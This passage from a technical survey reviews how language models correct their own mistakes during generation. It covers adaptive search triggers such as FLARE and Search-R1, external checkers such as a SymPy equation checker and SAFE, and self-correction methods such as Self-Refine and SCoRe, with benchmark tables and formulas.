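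*Am I on the Right Track?* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows a typical trace from Search-R1, in which the model is asked who will take the throne after the queen dies. The model uses the question as its search query and finds a page on the British succession, where it learns that the heir apparent takes over. It then looks for the heir apparent's name and answers Charles. In the paper's tests, better search engines led to shorter traces and better answers, so some of what looks like poor judgement in an agent may be caused by its search engine.

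| System | When it searches | Query | Text already written |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | A drafted sentence has a token below the threshold | The draft without its doubtful tokens, or a question about them | Deletes the draft, keeps earlier sentences |
| IRCoT | After every sentence of reasoning | That sentence | Keeps it while searching, then starts the answer afresh |
| Self-RAG | The model writes a retrieval token | The question and the last sentence | Keeps it, then picks the best of several next sentences |
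| DRAGIN | A token is both uncertain and influential | The words with the most attention | Cuts from the doubtful token onwards |
| Search-o1 | The model writes a query, as instructed | The model's own | Keeps everything |
| Search-R1 | The model writes a query, as trained | The model's own | Keeps everything |

### What becomes of the doubtful claim

The last column matters most for correcting mistakes. FLARE discards a doubtful sentence before the evidence arrives, so the model never has to contradict itself. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning trace that Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, and searches a few lines later. The prefix then contains both the claim and a passage that refutes it. The model has to detect the conflict and reject its own statement, which many models are bad at.

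However, FLARE can delete only the sentence it has just drafted. If the model was confident in an earlier sentence that was wrong, that sentence stays in the answer even if a later search finds a passage that contradicts it. DRAGIN deletes even less. In the Biden example, it would keep "Joe Biden attended the University of", which fits Delaware but would be a problem if the correct name didn't start with "University of". A model with a reasoning trace can return to any earlier claim, and models trained to reason recover from most planted errors.

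IRCoT discards its reasoning before the final answer and starts afresh, with every retrieved passage available from the first word. Trivedi and colleagues also tried taking the answer directly from the running reasoning, which did worse. This is consistent with the idea that early sentences influence later ones, but having every passage from the start could explain the difference by itself.

An agent can avoid the problem by searching before it states anything, as Search-R1 does in the example about the throne. Errors can arise when it writes from memory first or when an early search goes wrong. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *R²-Searcher* that search agents tend to carry such errors forward and get trapped in a cycle of bad searches and bad reasoning. They train an agent to write after each search whether the results are sufficient, insufficient or irrelevant, and to adjust the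 next query accordingly. The earlier text stays in place, so this helps only if the agent acts on its assessment.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of deletion, because the systems also differ in what triggers a search and what query they use. A fair test would run one system twice with the same searches, deleting the doubtful sentence in one run and keeping it in the other.

### One search or several?

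*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk et al., 2025) compared many of these methods using the same model (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters), the same search engine, and 500 questions from each of six collections. Questions in Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA mostly ask for a single fact, while those in 2WikiMultihopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue require several linked facts. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the correct answer and the average number of calls per question across the six collections.

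| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| One search at the start | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IRCoT | 47.8 | 26.8 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
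| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

With 500 questions in each collection, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance. The clearest gain is on 2WikiMultihopQA, where IRCoT and DRAGIN beat a single search by about 8 points. On Natural Questions and SQuAD, a single search was at least as good as any of the three methods and used much less computation. FLARE beat a single search on only two of the six collections. Irrelevant passages can also do harm, and on TriviaQA a single search did slightly worse than no search.

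Training a model to search can work better than only instructing it to. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, compared systems on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, across seven question collections. Search-o1, which only instructs the model to search, averaged 48.1%, almost the same as a single search at 48.0%. However, Search-o1 was designed for reasoning models, and Qwen2.5-7B is not one. Search-R1, which trains the model to search, averaged 60.4%, and Sun and colleagues' own system averaged 69.3%. The advantage over a single search was again greatest on questions that require linking facts. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Search-R1 scored 63.6% and a single search 21.6%. On PopQA, which asks for single facts, the single search scored higher, at 65.7% to Search-R1's 56.5%.

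Some of Search-R1's lead may come from practice at answering such questions, since the single-search model had no extra training. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores for a 3-billion-parameter model: 22.9% after reinforcement learning without a search engine, 27.0% with a single search and no training, and 30.3% with Search-R1. Practice alone therefore can't explain the lead. Comparing Search-R1 with a model trained in the same way to use exactly one search would show how much the later searches add.

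### Is the model's confidence a good trigger?

FLARE treats a low probability as a sign of missing knowledge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested how well each method's score separated questions the model could answer without documents from those it couldn't. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, FLARE scored 0.51 to 0.62 across the six collections and DRAGIN scored 0.46 to 0.58. The average entropy over the whole answer scored higher, at 0.62 to 0.74, probably because uncertainty about wording at one point affects an average less. The test is a little unfair to FLARE and DRAGIN because they have to decide when to retrieve within an answer, not judge a whole question.

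The software can also use average entropy, which takes little computation, to decide whether to search. The model first answers from memory, and the software searches only if the answer looks uncertain. On TriviaQA, this rule searched for 30% of questions and got 65.0% right, compared with 61.0% when it always searched. On the other five collections, it searched for at least 88% of questions and had almost the same accuracy as searching once for every question. The rule avoids many searches only where the model already knows many of the answers.

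Confidence is also informative at the level of a single step. Sun and colleagues took 50,000 intermediate points in reasoning traces and had Qwen2.5-7B write 32 short conclusions at each, without the newly retrieved passages. They measured the uncertainty of a conclusion with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ in context $c$ as

$$U = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid c, x_{<t})$$

and found that accuracy generally fell as the average $U$ rose. An average over 32 samples is much steadier than one draft, but sampling 32 conclusions before every step would be far too slow for live use. Sun and colleagues use the relationship only in training. A fitted curve converts uncertainty into an estimated chance of being right, $R$, and each search earns the change that its passages bring about:

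$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with passages}} - R_{\text{without passages}}$$

A search that raises the estimate from 0.40 to 0.75 scores 0.35. A search for something the model already knew might raise the estimate only from 0.90 to 0.91, for a score of 0.01. A step without a search scores well if $R$ is above a fixed reference level and badly if it is below.

*Search Wisely* instead measures the model's confidence in the query. When the researchers sorted Search-R1's responses by the probability of the least probable token in their queries, the more confident group was more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other 6. They then trained a model with a stricter reward, given for a correct answer only if every query token had a probability above 0.4. Average accuracy rose from 30.9% to 34.4%.

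A model's choice not to search can be a useful signal too. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) let a model decide whether to look things up while solving mathematics problems. The model searched on 7% of the problems in GSM8K, and overall accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.2%. That gain is about 15 problems out of 1,319 and could be luck. The model was usually right when it chose not to search, which is the more useful finding.

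The best trigger may be one trained to use the model's uncertainty. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) trained a separate policy to decide when to interrupt a reasoning model, based on the model's uncertainty over a whole step. On MuSiQue, this method scored 71.2% for word overlap with the correct answers and used 1.8 searches per question, while IRCoT scored 65.4% and used 3.4.

### Searching too often and too seldom

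*Over-searching* means looking up what the model already knows, and *under-searching* means not searching when it needs to. *Search Wisely* measured both in Search-R1 and a similar agent called R1-Searcher. To detect over-searching, the researchers had each agent answer its own queries from memory and the preceding text. Search-R1 didn't need 27.7% of its searches, and R1-Searcher didn't need 20.2%. For under-searching, they measured the error rate in steps where the agent didn't search, which was 34% for Search-R1 and 63% for R1-Searcher.

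The second pair of figures overstates how often agents search too little, because an agent can also reason badly from evidence it already has. *MetaRAG* (2026) used a stricter test, in which a judge counted an answer as premature only if the agent clearly should have searched again first. An agent trained with an earlier method answered too soon on 35.6% of questions. *MetaRAG*'s training reduced this rate to 30.1%.

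Searching too little is worse for correction than searching too much, because it leaves an unsupported claim in the prefix with nothing to contradict it. But extra searches can also waste time and lower accuracy. *AutoSearch* (2026) made a 14-billion-parameter model search a fixed number of times. On Natural Questions, the model came close to its best accuracy with one search. On Bamboogle, where each question requires linking several facts, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell.

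A good agent therefore needs to redistribute its searches more than reduce them. Sun and colleagues' system made 21% fewer searches than its strongest rival on questions about single facts and 7% more on questions about linked facts, and it was more accurate on both kinds. All these agents had 14 billion parameters or fewer, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often the leading models of 2026 search needlessly or too late.

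### What the searches cost

Search engines are fast. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* reports an average of 171 milliseconds per search, so cutting 3.4 searches to 1.8 saves less than a third of a second. Running the model again takes most of the time. One method that Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared looks for inconsistencies between languages and between models. On Natural Questions, it needed 55 model calls and 7 searches per question and scored 49.4%, against 49.6% for one call and one search.

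The number of calls also doesn't show how long each one is. FLARE generates 64 tokens at every step, keeps the first sentence and discards the rest. A ten-sentence answer therefore takes 640 tokens of drafts before any rewriting, and FLARE typically rewrites 30% to 60% of its sentences. FLARE also puts new passages before the question, so the software has to redo its stored computations for all the text after them. Search-o1 and Search-R1 add search results to the end of the text, so they can reuse the stored computations for everything before. Search-o1, however, uses extra tokens on a separate generation that condenses the documents.

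The last few points of accuracy can take many more searches. *MetaRAG* compared a version of its training that discouraged only over-searching with one that discouraged only under-searching. The first averaged 41.3% accuracy with 1.33 searches per question and the second 42.4% with 2.56, so nearly doubling the searches gained about one more correct answer per hundred questions.

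## Can an outside checker correct a mistake as it happens?

An outside checker can correct a mistake during generation if it can test the faulty step and the model can repair that step once the checker flags it. A *checker* is a program or second model that tests a step of the output and reports whether it is correct. Because it tests the text rather than the probabilities the model assigned to it, a checker can catch confident mistakes that a trigger based on low confidence would miss.

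### Testing equations while the model writes

Elimelech and colleagues at the Technion built a mathematics checker around SymPy, a free algebra program. The checker runs on the CPU while the model keeps writing on the GPU.

1. *Extract.* The software scans each new chunk of output for completed equations. It splits a chain such as $a = b = c$ into $a = b$ and $b = c$.
2. *Filter.* It skips equations that probably don't assert that two expressions are equal. For example, $x = \theta/A$ is probably a definition, and $x^2 + 2x + 1 = 0$ is a condition to solve.
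3. *Test.* SymPy computes both sides. If they contain unknowns, it substitutes sample values and compares the results within a small tolerance.
4. *Correct.* If the test fails, the software rolls back to the end of the faulty step and inserts its message with the two values, such as −0.193147 for the left side and 0.140186 for the right. The model continues from there. The software makes at most three such corrections per question.

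Suppose the model writes $(x+2)^2 = x^2 + 4$. At $x = 3$ the left side is 25 and the right side is 13, so the equation fails. At $x = 0$ both sides are 4, so a false equation can pass if the checker happens to sample such a value.

Each test takes 22 to 25 milliseconds of CPU time. The model writes little in that time, so a rollback discards an average of only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens, depending on the model.

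Elimelech and colleagues tested the checker on 2,700 easy and intermediate problems from ASyMOB, their own collection of symbolic mathematics problems. Three open models attempted every problem five times with the checker and five times without it.

| | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without the checker | 62.4% | 45.2% | 23.4% |
| Correct with the checker | 68.0% | 48.2% | 24.8% |
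| Tokens per answer without the checker | 3,320 | 2,579 | 1,753 |
| Tokens per answer with the checker | 3,520 | 2,748 | 1,877 |
| Share of answers interrupted | 53.1% | 41.5% | 21.8% |
| Gain among flagged answers, in points | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 |

The 6–7% increase in tokens comes almost entirely from models redoing their work after a correction. Qwen3-30B also became more consistent, solving 958 problems on all five attempts, up from 796. The gain for Qwen3-4B is not much larger than the variation between its runs.

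### Where the gain comes from

The last row of the table compares *flagged* answers, meaning those with at least one failed equation. To find them among the answers written without the checker, Elimelech and colleagues ran the same tests on the finished text. Accuracy rose among flagged answers and barely changed among the rest, so the overall gain should be roughly

$$\text{overall gain} \approx \text{share flagged} \times \text{gain among flagged answers}$$

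For Qwen3-30B this gives 0.53 × 10.2 = 5.4 points, close to the observed 5.6. For Gemma it gives 2.7 against an observed 3.0, and for Qwen3-4B it gives 1.3 against 1.4. Qwen3-4B made the most mistakes, but the checker flagged the fewest of its answers. It may go wrong more often in ways that don't produce a false equation, and its shorter answers give the checker less to test.

About half or more of Qwen3-30B's flagged answers were right without the checker's help, either because the model fixed the slip itself or because the flag was a false alarm. Without the checker, Qwen3-30B got 37.6% of answers wrong, and no model had failed equations in more than 72% of its wrong answers. Answers that were both flagged and wrong therefore made up at most 27% of all Qwen3-30B's answers, while more than half of its answers were flagged.

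Elimelech and colleagues also report that 21–51% of the wrong answers with failed equations became correct when the checker was on. This range probably overstates the checker's effect, because the checked answers were new attempts. A model that solves a problem half the time will often solve it on a second attempt without help. The gain among flagged answers is a better measure because it compares average accuracy with and without the checker.

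The checker helped most on problems a model solved only some of the time. Elimelech and colleagues sorted problems by the number of correct answers in four unchecked attempts, then measured the gain on a fifth. The separate attempt matters because a problem that went badly four times through bad luck will tend to go better the next time, even without a checker. For Qwen3-30B, problems with one to three successes gained 8.4 to 8.8 points and accounted for about 82% of the total improvement.

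A distinction in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), helps explain this. Random errors vary from one attempt to the next, while systematic errors recur. If a model solves a problem in two attempts out of four, it has a method that works but sometimes slips in carrying it out, and a report of the slip lets it return to that method. If it fails every time, it probably lacks a method, and learning that two numbers differ doesn't supply one. Problems that the model always solves leave no room for improvement. But four failures don't prove that a problem is out of reach, and Gemma also improved on problems that it had failed four times.

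The experiment doesn't show how much of the message matters. Tsui found that the word "Wait" alone prompts many models to correct a planted error, and Elimelech and colleagues report no run in which the software inserted only that word after a failed equation. The numbers in the message may therefore matter less than its timing.

### Why the location matters

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested separately whether models can find mistakes and whether they can fix them. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces from Google's PaLM 2 on tasks such as sorting words and multistep arithmetic, and asked five models to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. The best model, GPT-4, was right 52.9% of the time, although people with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly about where the mistakes were. Newer models may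 well be better at finding mistakes.

To test whether PaLM 2 could fix a mistake once it had been located, Tyen and colleagues cut each reasoning trace just before the first wrong step and had the model write that step again. The new step was often identical to the old one, so they drew up to eight random samples to get a different one. PaLM 2 then finished the trace from the new step. Depending on the task, this corrected 18–44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5–22% when they cut at a random step.

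PaLM 2 received no message. The location only determined where the software cut the trace and which step it rejected, and that was enough to correct many answers. A message that names the faulty line gives a model the same information without removing the line. The model then doesn't have to search its whole trace for a mistake, which these models did badly.

Even a rollback to the right place can do harm, because some traces reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Tyen and colleagues calculated that on one task, their procedure would raise accuracy to 68.6% if it started at 50%, but lower it to 92.8% if it started at 99%.

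In simulations, the location given for the mistake had to be right about 60–70% of the time before the method gained more than it lost on most tasks. The paper's trained classifier, a small model that predicts the faulty step, was right only 6–38% of the time. An equation checker has an advantage because the position of a false equation in the text is the location of an error.

### Checking rules with a forked model

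Many mistakes appear in free text rather than in equations, so *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn the text into something a program can test. At intervals, the software starts a copy of the model from the text so far and prompts it to list the relevant facts, such as the moves made through a maze. Ordinary code then tests those facts against the rules while the original model keeps writing. If the test fails, the software returns the original model to the point where the copy started and inserts the feedback. After five corrections, the system gives no solution.

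This approach can test moves in a maze, clues in a logic puzzle, computer code and compliance with company policy. In one retail task, for example, a refund must go back to the original payment method. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the testing code from policy documents. When an agent is about to change a record, the system makes it wait for the test to finish.

Some mistakes affect much more text before the system catches them than they would with an equation checker. In the puzzle experiments, the system checked the trace once every 40 paragraph breaks. Extraction was reliable in the maze tests, where the copy listed a wrong fact in 5 of about 12,000 cases.

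Most of the improvement came from the first correction. Bhat and colleagues replayed traces from multiple-choice maze questions and forced the model to answer at each correction, with and without the feedback. At the first correction, the feedback raised the probability of the right option from 0.40 to 0.88.

They also compared checking along the way with checking only the final answer, allowing up to four attempts. The benefit depended on how easy the final answer was to test:

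| | Final answer only | Along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24: accuracy | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Game of 24: tokens, relative to one unchecked attempt | 106% | 69% |
| Maze: accuracy | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Maze: tokens, relative to one unchecked attempt | 100% | 133% |

In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, so a program can easily recognise a wrong final answer. Early checks in this game saved tokens but did not improve accuracy. In the maze questions, the final check added no tokens, so it seems to have rejected almost nothing. Early checks caught mistakes that the final check missed.

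On simulated telephone-support tasks, a Qwen3 agent's success rate rose from 32% to 88%, but this result needs more caution because most of the gain depended on knowledge that wasn't in the written policy. Rules taken from the policy raised the rate only to 42%. It reached 71% after the researchers studied failed runs and added rules that the policy lacked, such as requiring the agent to add exactly 2 GB of data where the policy allowed up to 2 GB. Adding a small model that listed the actions each request called for raised it to 88%.

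Bhat and colleagues also model when such corrections should help. Let $d$ be the chance that a sound trace goes wrong at the next step, and $r$ the chance that a faulty one recovers without help. Let $c$ be the chance that the checker catches a fault, and $f$ the chance that the model then repairs it. If there are no false alarms, the recovery rate rises from $r$ to

$$r' = cf + (1-c)r$$

and the long-run share of time that the trace is sound rises from $r/(r+d)$ to $r'/(r'+d)$. Suppose $d$ and $r$ are both 0.05, while $c$ and $f$ are both 0.5. Then $r'$ is 0.275, and the share rises from 50% to 85%. Corrections help whenever $f$ exceeds $r$, which means that the model repairs a fault more often with feedback than without. The formula is only a rough guide. With values measured on two telephone-support rules, it predicts that 69% of traces comply in the long run, but the measured rate was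 100%.

### Checking facts with a second model

*Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) presents Streaming-VR, which checks factual claims. One model writes the answer, a second labels each new sentence true or false, and a third rewrites those labelled false. The second model, which was trained for this task, labelled 82–93% of test sentences correctly. The test may have been easier than real use, because its false sentences were made by having GPT-4o alter true ones.

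Repairing individual sentences took 3.07 seconds per answer on average, compared with 5.98 seconds for rewriting the whole answer. Running the writer and the checker together needed about 44 GB of GPU memory, even though both were small models.

However, Ko and colleagues simulated the streaming by splitting finished answers into sentences and repairing those, so the model writing the answer never continued from a corrected sentence. Their experiment shows that repairing sentences takes less work than rewriting the whole answer, but it doesn't show that an early repair prevents later mistakes.

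The quality of the final answers depended mostly on the model that did the rewriting. On ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions, GPT-4o's rewriting raised the factual score of Mistral 7B's answers from 20.7 to 29.6 and that of Llama-3.1-8B's from 23.7 to 29.4. But it lowered the score of GPT-4o's own answers from 34.8 to 29.4.

Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, built a system that checks a model's reasoning against a set of passages. The model answers a question one small step at a time, and a trained checker with 8 billion parameters reviews each step before the next begins. In one example, the question is whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The answering model places Lake Eden in New York because one passage describes a town there called Eden. The checker cites another passage, which places the lake in Alberta, Canada.

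Besides contradictions like this, the checker can detect missing links and repeated steps. With the checker, average accuracy across five models and three question collections rose from 76.7% to 85.6%. When the models checked their own steps instead, accuracy fell to 75.2%.

Kwon and colleagues also varied the checker's message. A diagnosis says what is wrong, and guidance says what to do next.

| Message | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
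|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 77.8% | 66.6% | 80.6% |
| Diagnosis only | 81.9% | 77.9% | 84.3% |
| Guidance only | 85.5% | 85.4% | 85.9% |
| Both | 86.2% | 85.4% | 86.3% |

Guidance may help partly because it can contain the answer to a step. In the Lake Eden example, the checker's guidance includes the fact that the lake is in Alberta. The checker was also trained on questions from the same three collections, and the five models started between 67% and 81% but all finished between 84% and 86%. Some of the improvement probably comes from the checker's own ability to answer these questions. The equation checker never supplies a corrected step, so its smaller gains are better evidence that models can repair their own work.

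Guidance doesn't always work. Kwon and colleagues saw models ignore correct instructions and repeat the mistake. Two stronger models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained about 3 points each, but they were tested on only 300 questions, so chance could explain the gains.

### Delay and computation

| System | When the model waits | What happens to the faulty text | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
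| Equation checker | Only after a failed test | Stays, with a message after it | 6–7% more tokens |
| interwhen | After a failed test, or before changing a record | Stays, with a message after it | Copies of the model, and testing code for each task |
| Streaming-VR | Briefly, at each sentence | Another model replaces it | A second model in memory and a third for rewriting |
| SAFE | After every step | The writer revises it | A second model that rereads the passages |

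A checker model uses GPU capacity that could otherwise produce answers. Across 3,000 questions, the SAFE checker processed 100.4 million tokens and the writer 43.8 million. The checker reused stored results from earlier steps for 95% of its tokens, which kept the computation manageable but didn't remove the wait after each step.

With up to four attempts allowed, Interwhen used 31% fewer tokens than a single unchecked attempt on Game of 24, but 2.8 times as many on a task that involved writing formal specifications for code.

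### Mistakes that pass every test

Depending on the model, 28–78% of the wrong answers in the Technion experiment contained no equation that failed the check. For example, if a model misreads 12 − (5 − 3) + 4 as 12 − (5 − 2) + 4 and works that out correctly, it answers 13. Every equation balances, so the checker finds no error.

A valid step can also start from a false premise. If the model incorrectly expands the bracket to 12 − 5 − 3 + 4, but does so in words, the checker has no equation to test. The model then writes 12 − 5 − 3 + 4 = 8, which is true but gives the wrong answer to the original question. The checker also cannot detect a bad strategy, such as a page of correct algebra that never isolates the unknown.

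Checkers that are themselves models can catch some of these mistakes. SAFE's checker reads the question as well as the passages, and in one case it reminded a model whose reasoning was leading to the director's name to answer with a film title. But the checker would accept a step that faithfully repeats a false passage. Interwhen can enforce only the rules somebody has given it.

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) addresses misread questions more directly. One model is given only the question and lists its facts and constraints, so mistakes in the reasoning can't influence the list. Software then checks the calculations in the reasoning trace and as many of the constraints as it can, and a language model judges the rest. The system needs the finished trace, so it cannot stop a mistake as it happens. If the model that lists the facts misreads the question in the same way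 as the model that answered it, the trace can still pass.

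## Does asking a model to check its own work help?

Asking a model to check its own work can help, but it can also lead the model to change right answers to wrong ones. In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model revises its own output without new information from outside. The inserted request to check contains no evidence and doesn't reveal whether anything is wrong. In most of the experiments below, the request comes after a finished answer, so the model writes its second answer with the entire first answer in the prefix.

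### Draft, critique and revise

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model do three jobs. It writes a draft, writes feedback on the draft, and then rewrites the draft using the feedback. The loop runs up to four times, and all earlier drafts and feedback stay in the prefix:

$$y_{t+1} = M(p, x, y_0, f_0, \dots, y_t, f_t)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $p$ the instruction to revise, $y$ a draft and $f$ the feedback on it. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $N$ one by one. In its feedback, the model says the program is slow and suggests the formula $N(N+1)/2$, which it uses in the next draft.

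The loop of feedback and revision worked well where a better draft is easy to recognise. GPT-4's success rate at speeding up programs rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. When ChatGPT had to write text containing 20 to 30 given concepts, the share it included rose from 44% to 67%. In mathematics, however, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5 didn't improve at all. ChatGPT's feedback on its mathematics was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. Gains in mathematics exceeded 5 percentage points only when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

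Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, applied a similar idea to agents that can retry a task. After each attempt, an evaluator scores the result. If the attempt failed, the model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the agent starts over with up to three of these notes in its prefix. In a text game about household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 trials. The evaluator in that game was a simple rule that triggered a note if the agent kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. On HotpotQA, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, and the agent retried only the questions it had got wrong.

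Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, added tools to the critique. Before it judges an answer, the model searches Google or runs its program in a code interpreter, and the results go into the feedback. Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without the tools. These are ChatGPT's scores, with AmbigNQ a collection of questions adapted from Natural Questions:

| | First answer | After critique without tools | After critique with tools |
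|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8K | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |

Most of the gain on factual questions came from search, as one would expect if the model lacked the fact. The interpreter improved ChatGPT's mathematics only slightly. It helped an older model, text-davinci-003, more: checking its answers lowered that model's GSM8K score from 70.1% to 68.3% without the interpreter, but raised it to 72.2% with it.

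### The objection of 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that some of the best-known gains from self-correction depended on knowing when the answer was wrong. They used three prompts, which asked the model to answer the question, review its answer, and answer again using the review. In one condition, the software compared each answer with the answer key and stopped as soon as the two matched, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. In the other, the model went through up to two rounds without the answer key. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full question sets and GPT-4 on 200 questions sampled from each.

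| | First answer | With the answer key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test, so a model whose answers are checked against an answer key can raise its score just by trying the remaining options. Without the key, GPT-3.5 lost half its accuracy after one round of checking its own answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant, and that asking the model to find problems makes it more likely to switch to one of them. A similar effect may explain why models abandon right answers when users challenge them.

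How much accuracy fell depended on the wording of the request. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion parameters, fell from 62.0% to 43.5% when the prompt asked the model to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. None of the three prompts that Huang and colleagues tried on Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy.

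They also found a flaw in the concept-writing test from *Self-Refine*. The original prompt didn't make it clear that the model had to include every concept, and that instruction came later, in the feedback step. When the instruction was in the first prompt, ChatGPT included 81.8% of the concepts in a single draft. Running the revision loop on those drafts lowered the figure to 75.1%.

### The arithmetic of a loop

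Let $a$ be the accuracy before a check, $b$ the share of right answers that the check breaks, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it fixes. The accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)c$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then checks its work. If it changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrects 20% of its wrong answers, it loses 8 right answers and gains 4, leaving 76. The score falls even though the model corrects wrong answers at twice the rate it spoils right ones, because it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

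Further rounds at these rates give 73.2%, then 71.2%, and so on down. The decline stops when breakages equal repairs, $ab = (1-a)c$, which happens at

$$a^* = \frac{c}{b+c}$$

or 66.7% in this example. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the path to that point for a single question:

$$a_t = a^* + (1-b-c)^t(a_0 - a^*)$$

Each round here removes 30% of the remaining distance to $a^*$, so a check helps only a model that starts below $a^*$. With the same $b$ and $c$, one round would raise an accuracy of 50% to 55%.

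In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) writes the condition for checking to raise accuracy as $c > b \cdot a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the model's initial accuracy, $b$ is the share of right answers it breaks, and $c$ is the share of wrong answers it fixes. The multiplier $a/(1-a)$ is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%, so for a given $c$, a more accurate model can break a smaller share of its right answers before checking stops helping. Reitich applies this to GPT-4's 2023 results on GSM8K, where the model had 191 of 200 answers right at first and 183 after one round of checking. Since it had only nine wrong answers to fix, it must have broken between 8 and 17 right ones, which puts $b$ between 4% and 9%. The totals are consistent with any $c$ from 0 to 100%.

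The formula is exact for one round but only a rough guide to several, because the rates don't stay constant. Models fix the easy mistakes first. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model fixed 20% of its errors in the first round and almost none after that, while GPT-3.5 and a Claude model had fixed 68% and 61% of theirs by the third. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's, and a model can often repair a slip by redoing the sum. Rates also vary between types of task. When Reitich used rates pooled over all tasks to predict the result of two successive steps, the prediction was off by 12 points for one group.

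### What training changed

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes SCoRe, a training method from Google DeepMind that made Gemini 1.5 Flash less likely to change right answers to wrong ones. Before this training, the model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised its answers.

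The first attempt, fine-tuning the model on examples of successful corrections, failed in two ways. The model learned to fix the kinds of mistakes in the examples, but by then it was making different ones. It also tended to leave its first answer almost unchanged. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both the first and second answers also caused the second problem, because a model that gives its best answer immediately and then repeats it gets as much reward as one that improves its answer.

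SCoRe has two stages. In the first, only the second answer earns a reward, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. This teaches the model to write a second answer that differs from the first. In the second stage both answers earn a reward, and the second also earns a bonus for progress:

$$\text{bonus} = \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Fixing a mistake adds $\alpha$ to the reward, changing a right answer to a wrong one subtracts $\alpha$, and repeating an answer adds nothing.

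| | First answer | $b$ | $c$ | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52.6% | 30.0% | 9.7% | 41.4% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 2.3% | 14.5% | 64.4% |

Most of the improvement in second answers came from the fall in $b$. Given the trained model's first answers, the second answers would have scored 62.5% with the new $b$ and the old $c$, but 47.8% with the old $b$ and the new $c$. Leaving out the first stage of training reduced the gain between answers from 4.4 to 2.2 points, and leaving out the second stage's bonus reduced it to 2.6. Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision, so later rounds may not work as well.

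Reasoning models learn to recheck doubtful steps within the reasoning trace, without being prompted, because reinforcement learning rewards them for reaching correct final answers after long reasoning. This is probably why Tsui found almost no blind spot in them. It also means that asking them to check their work afterward helps less.

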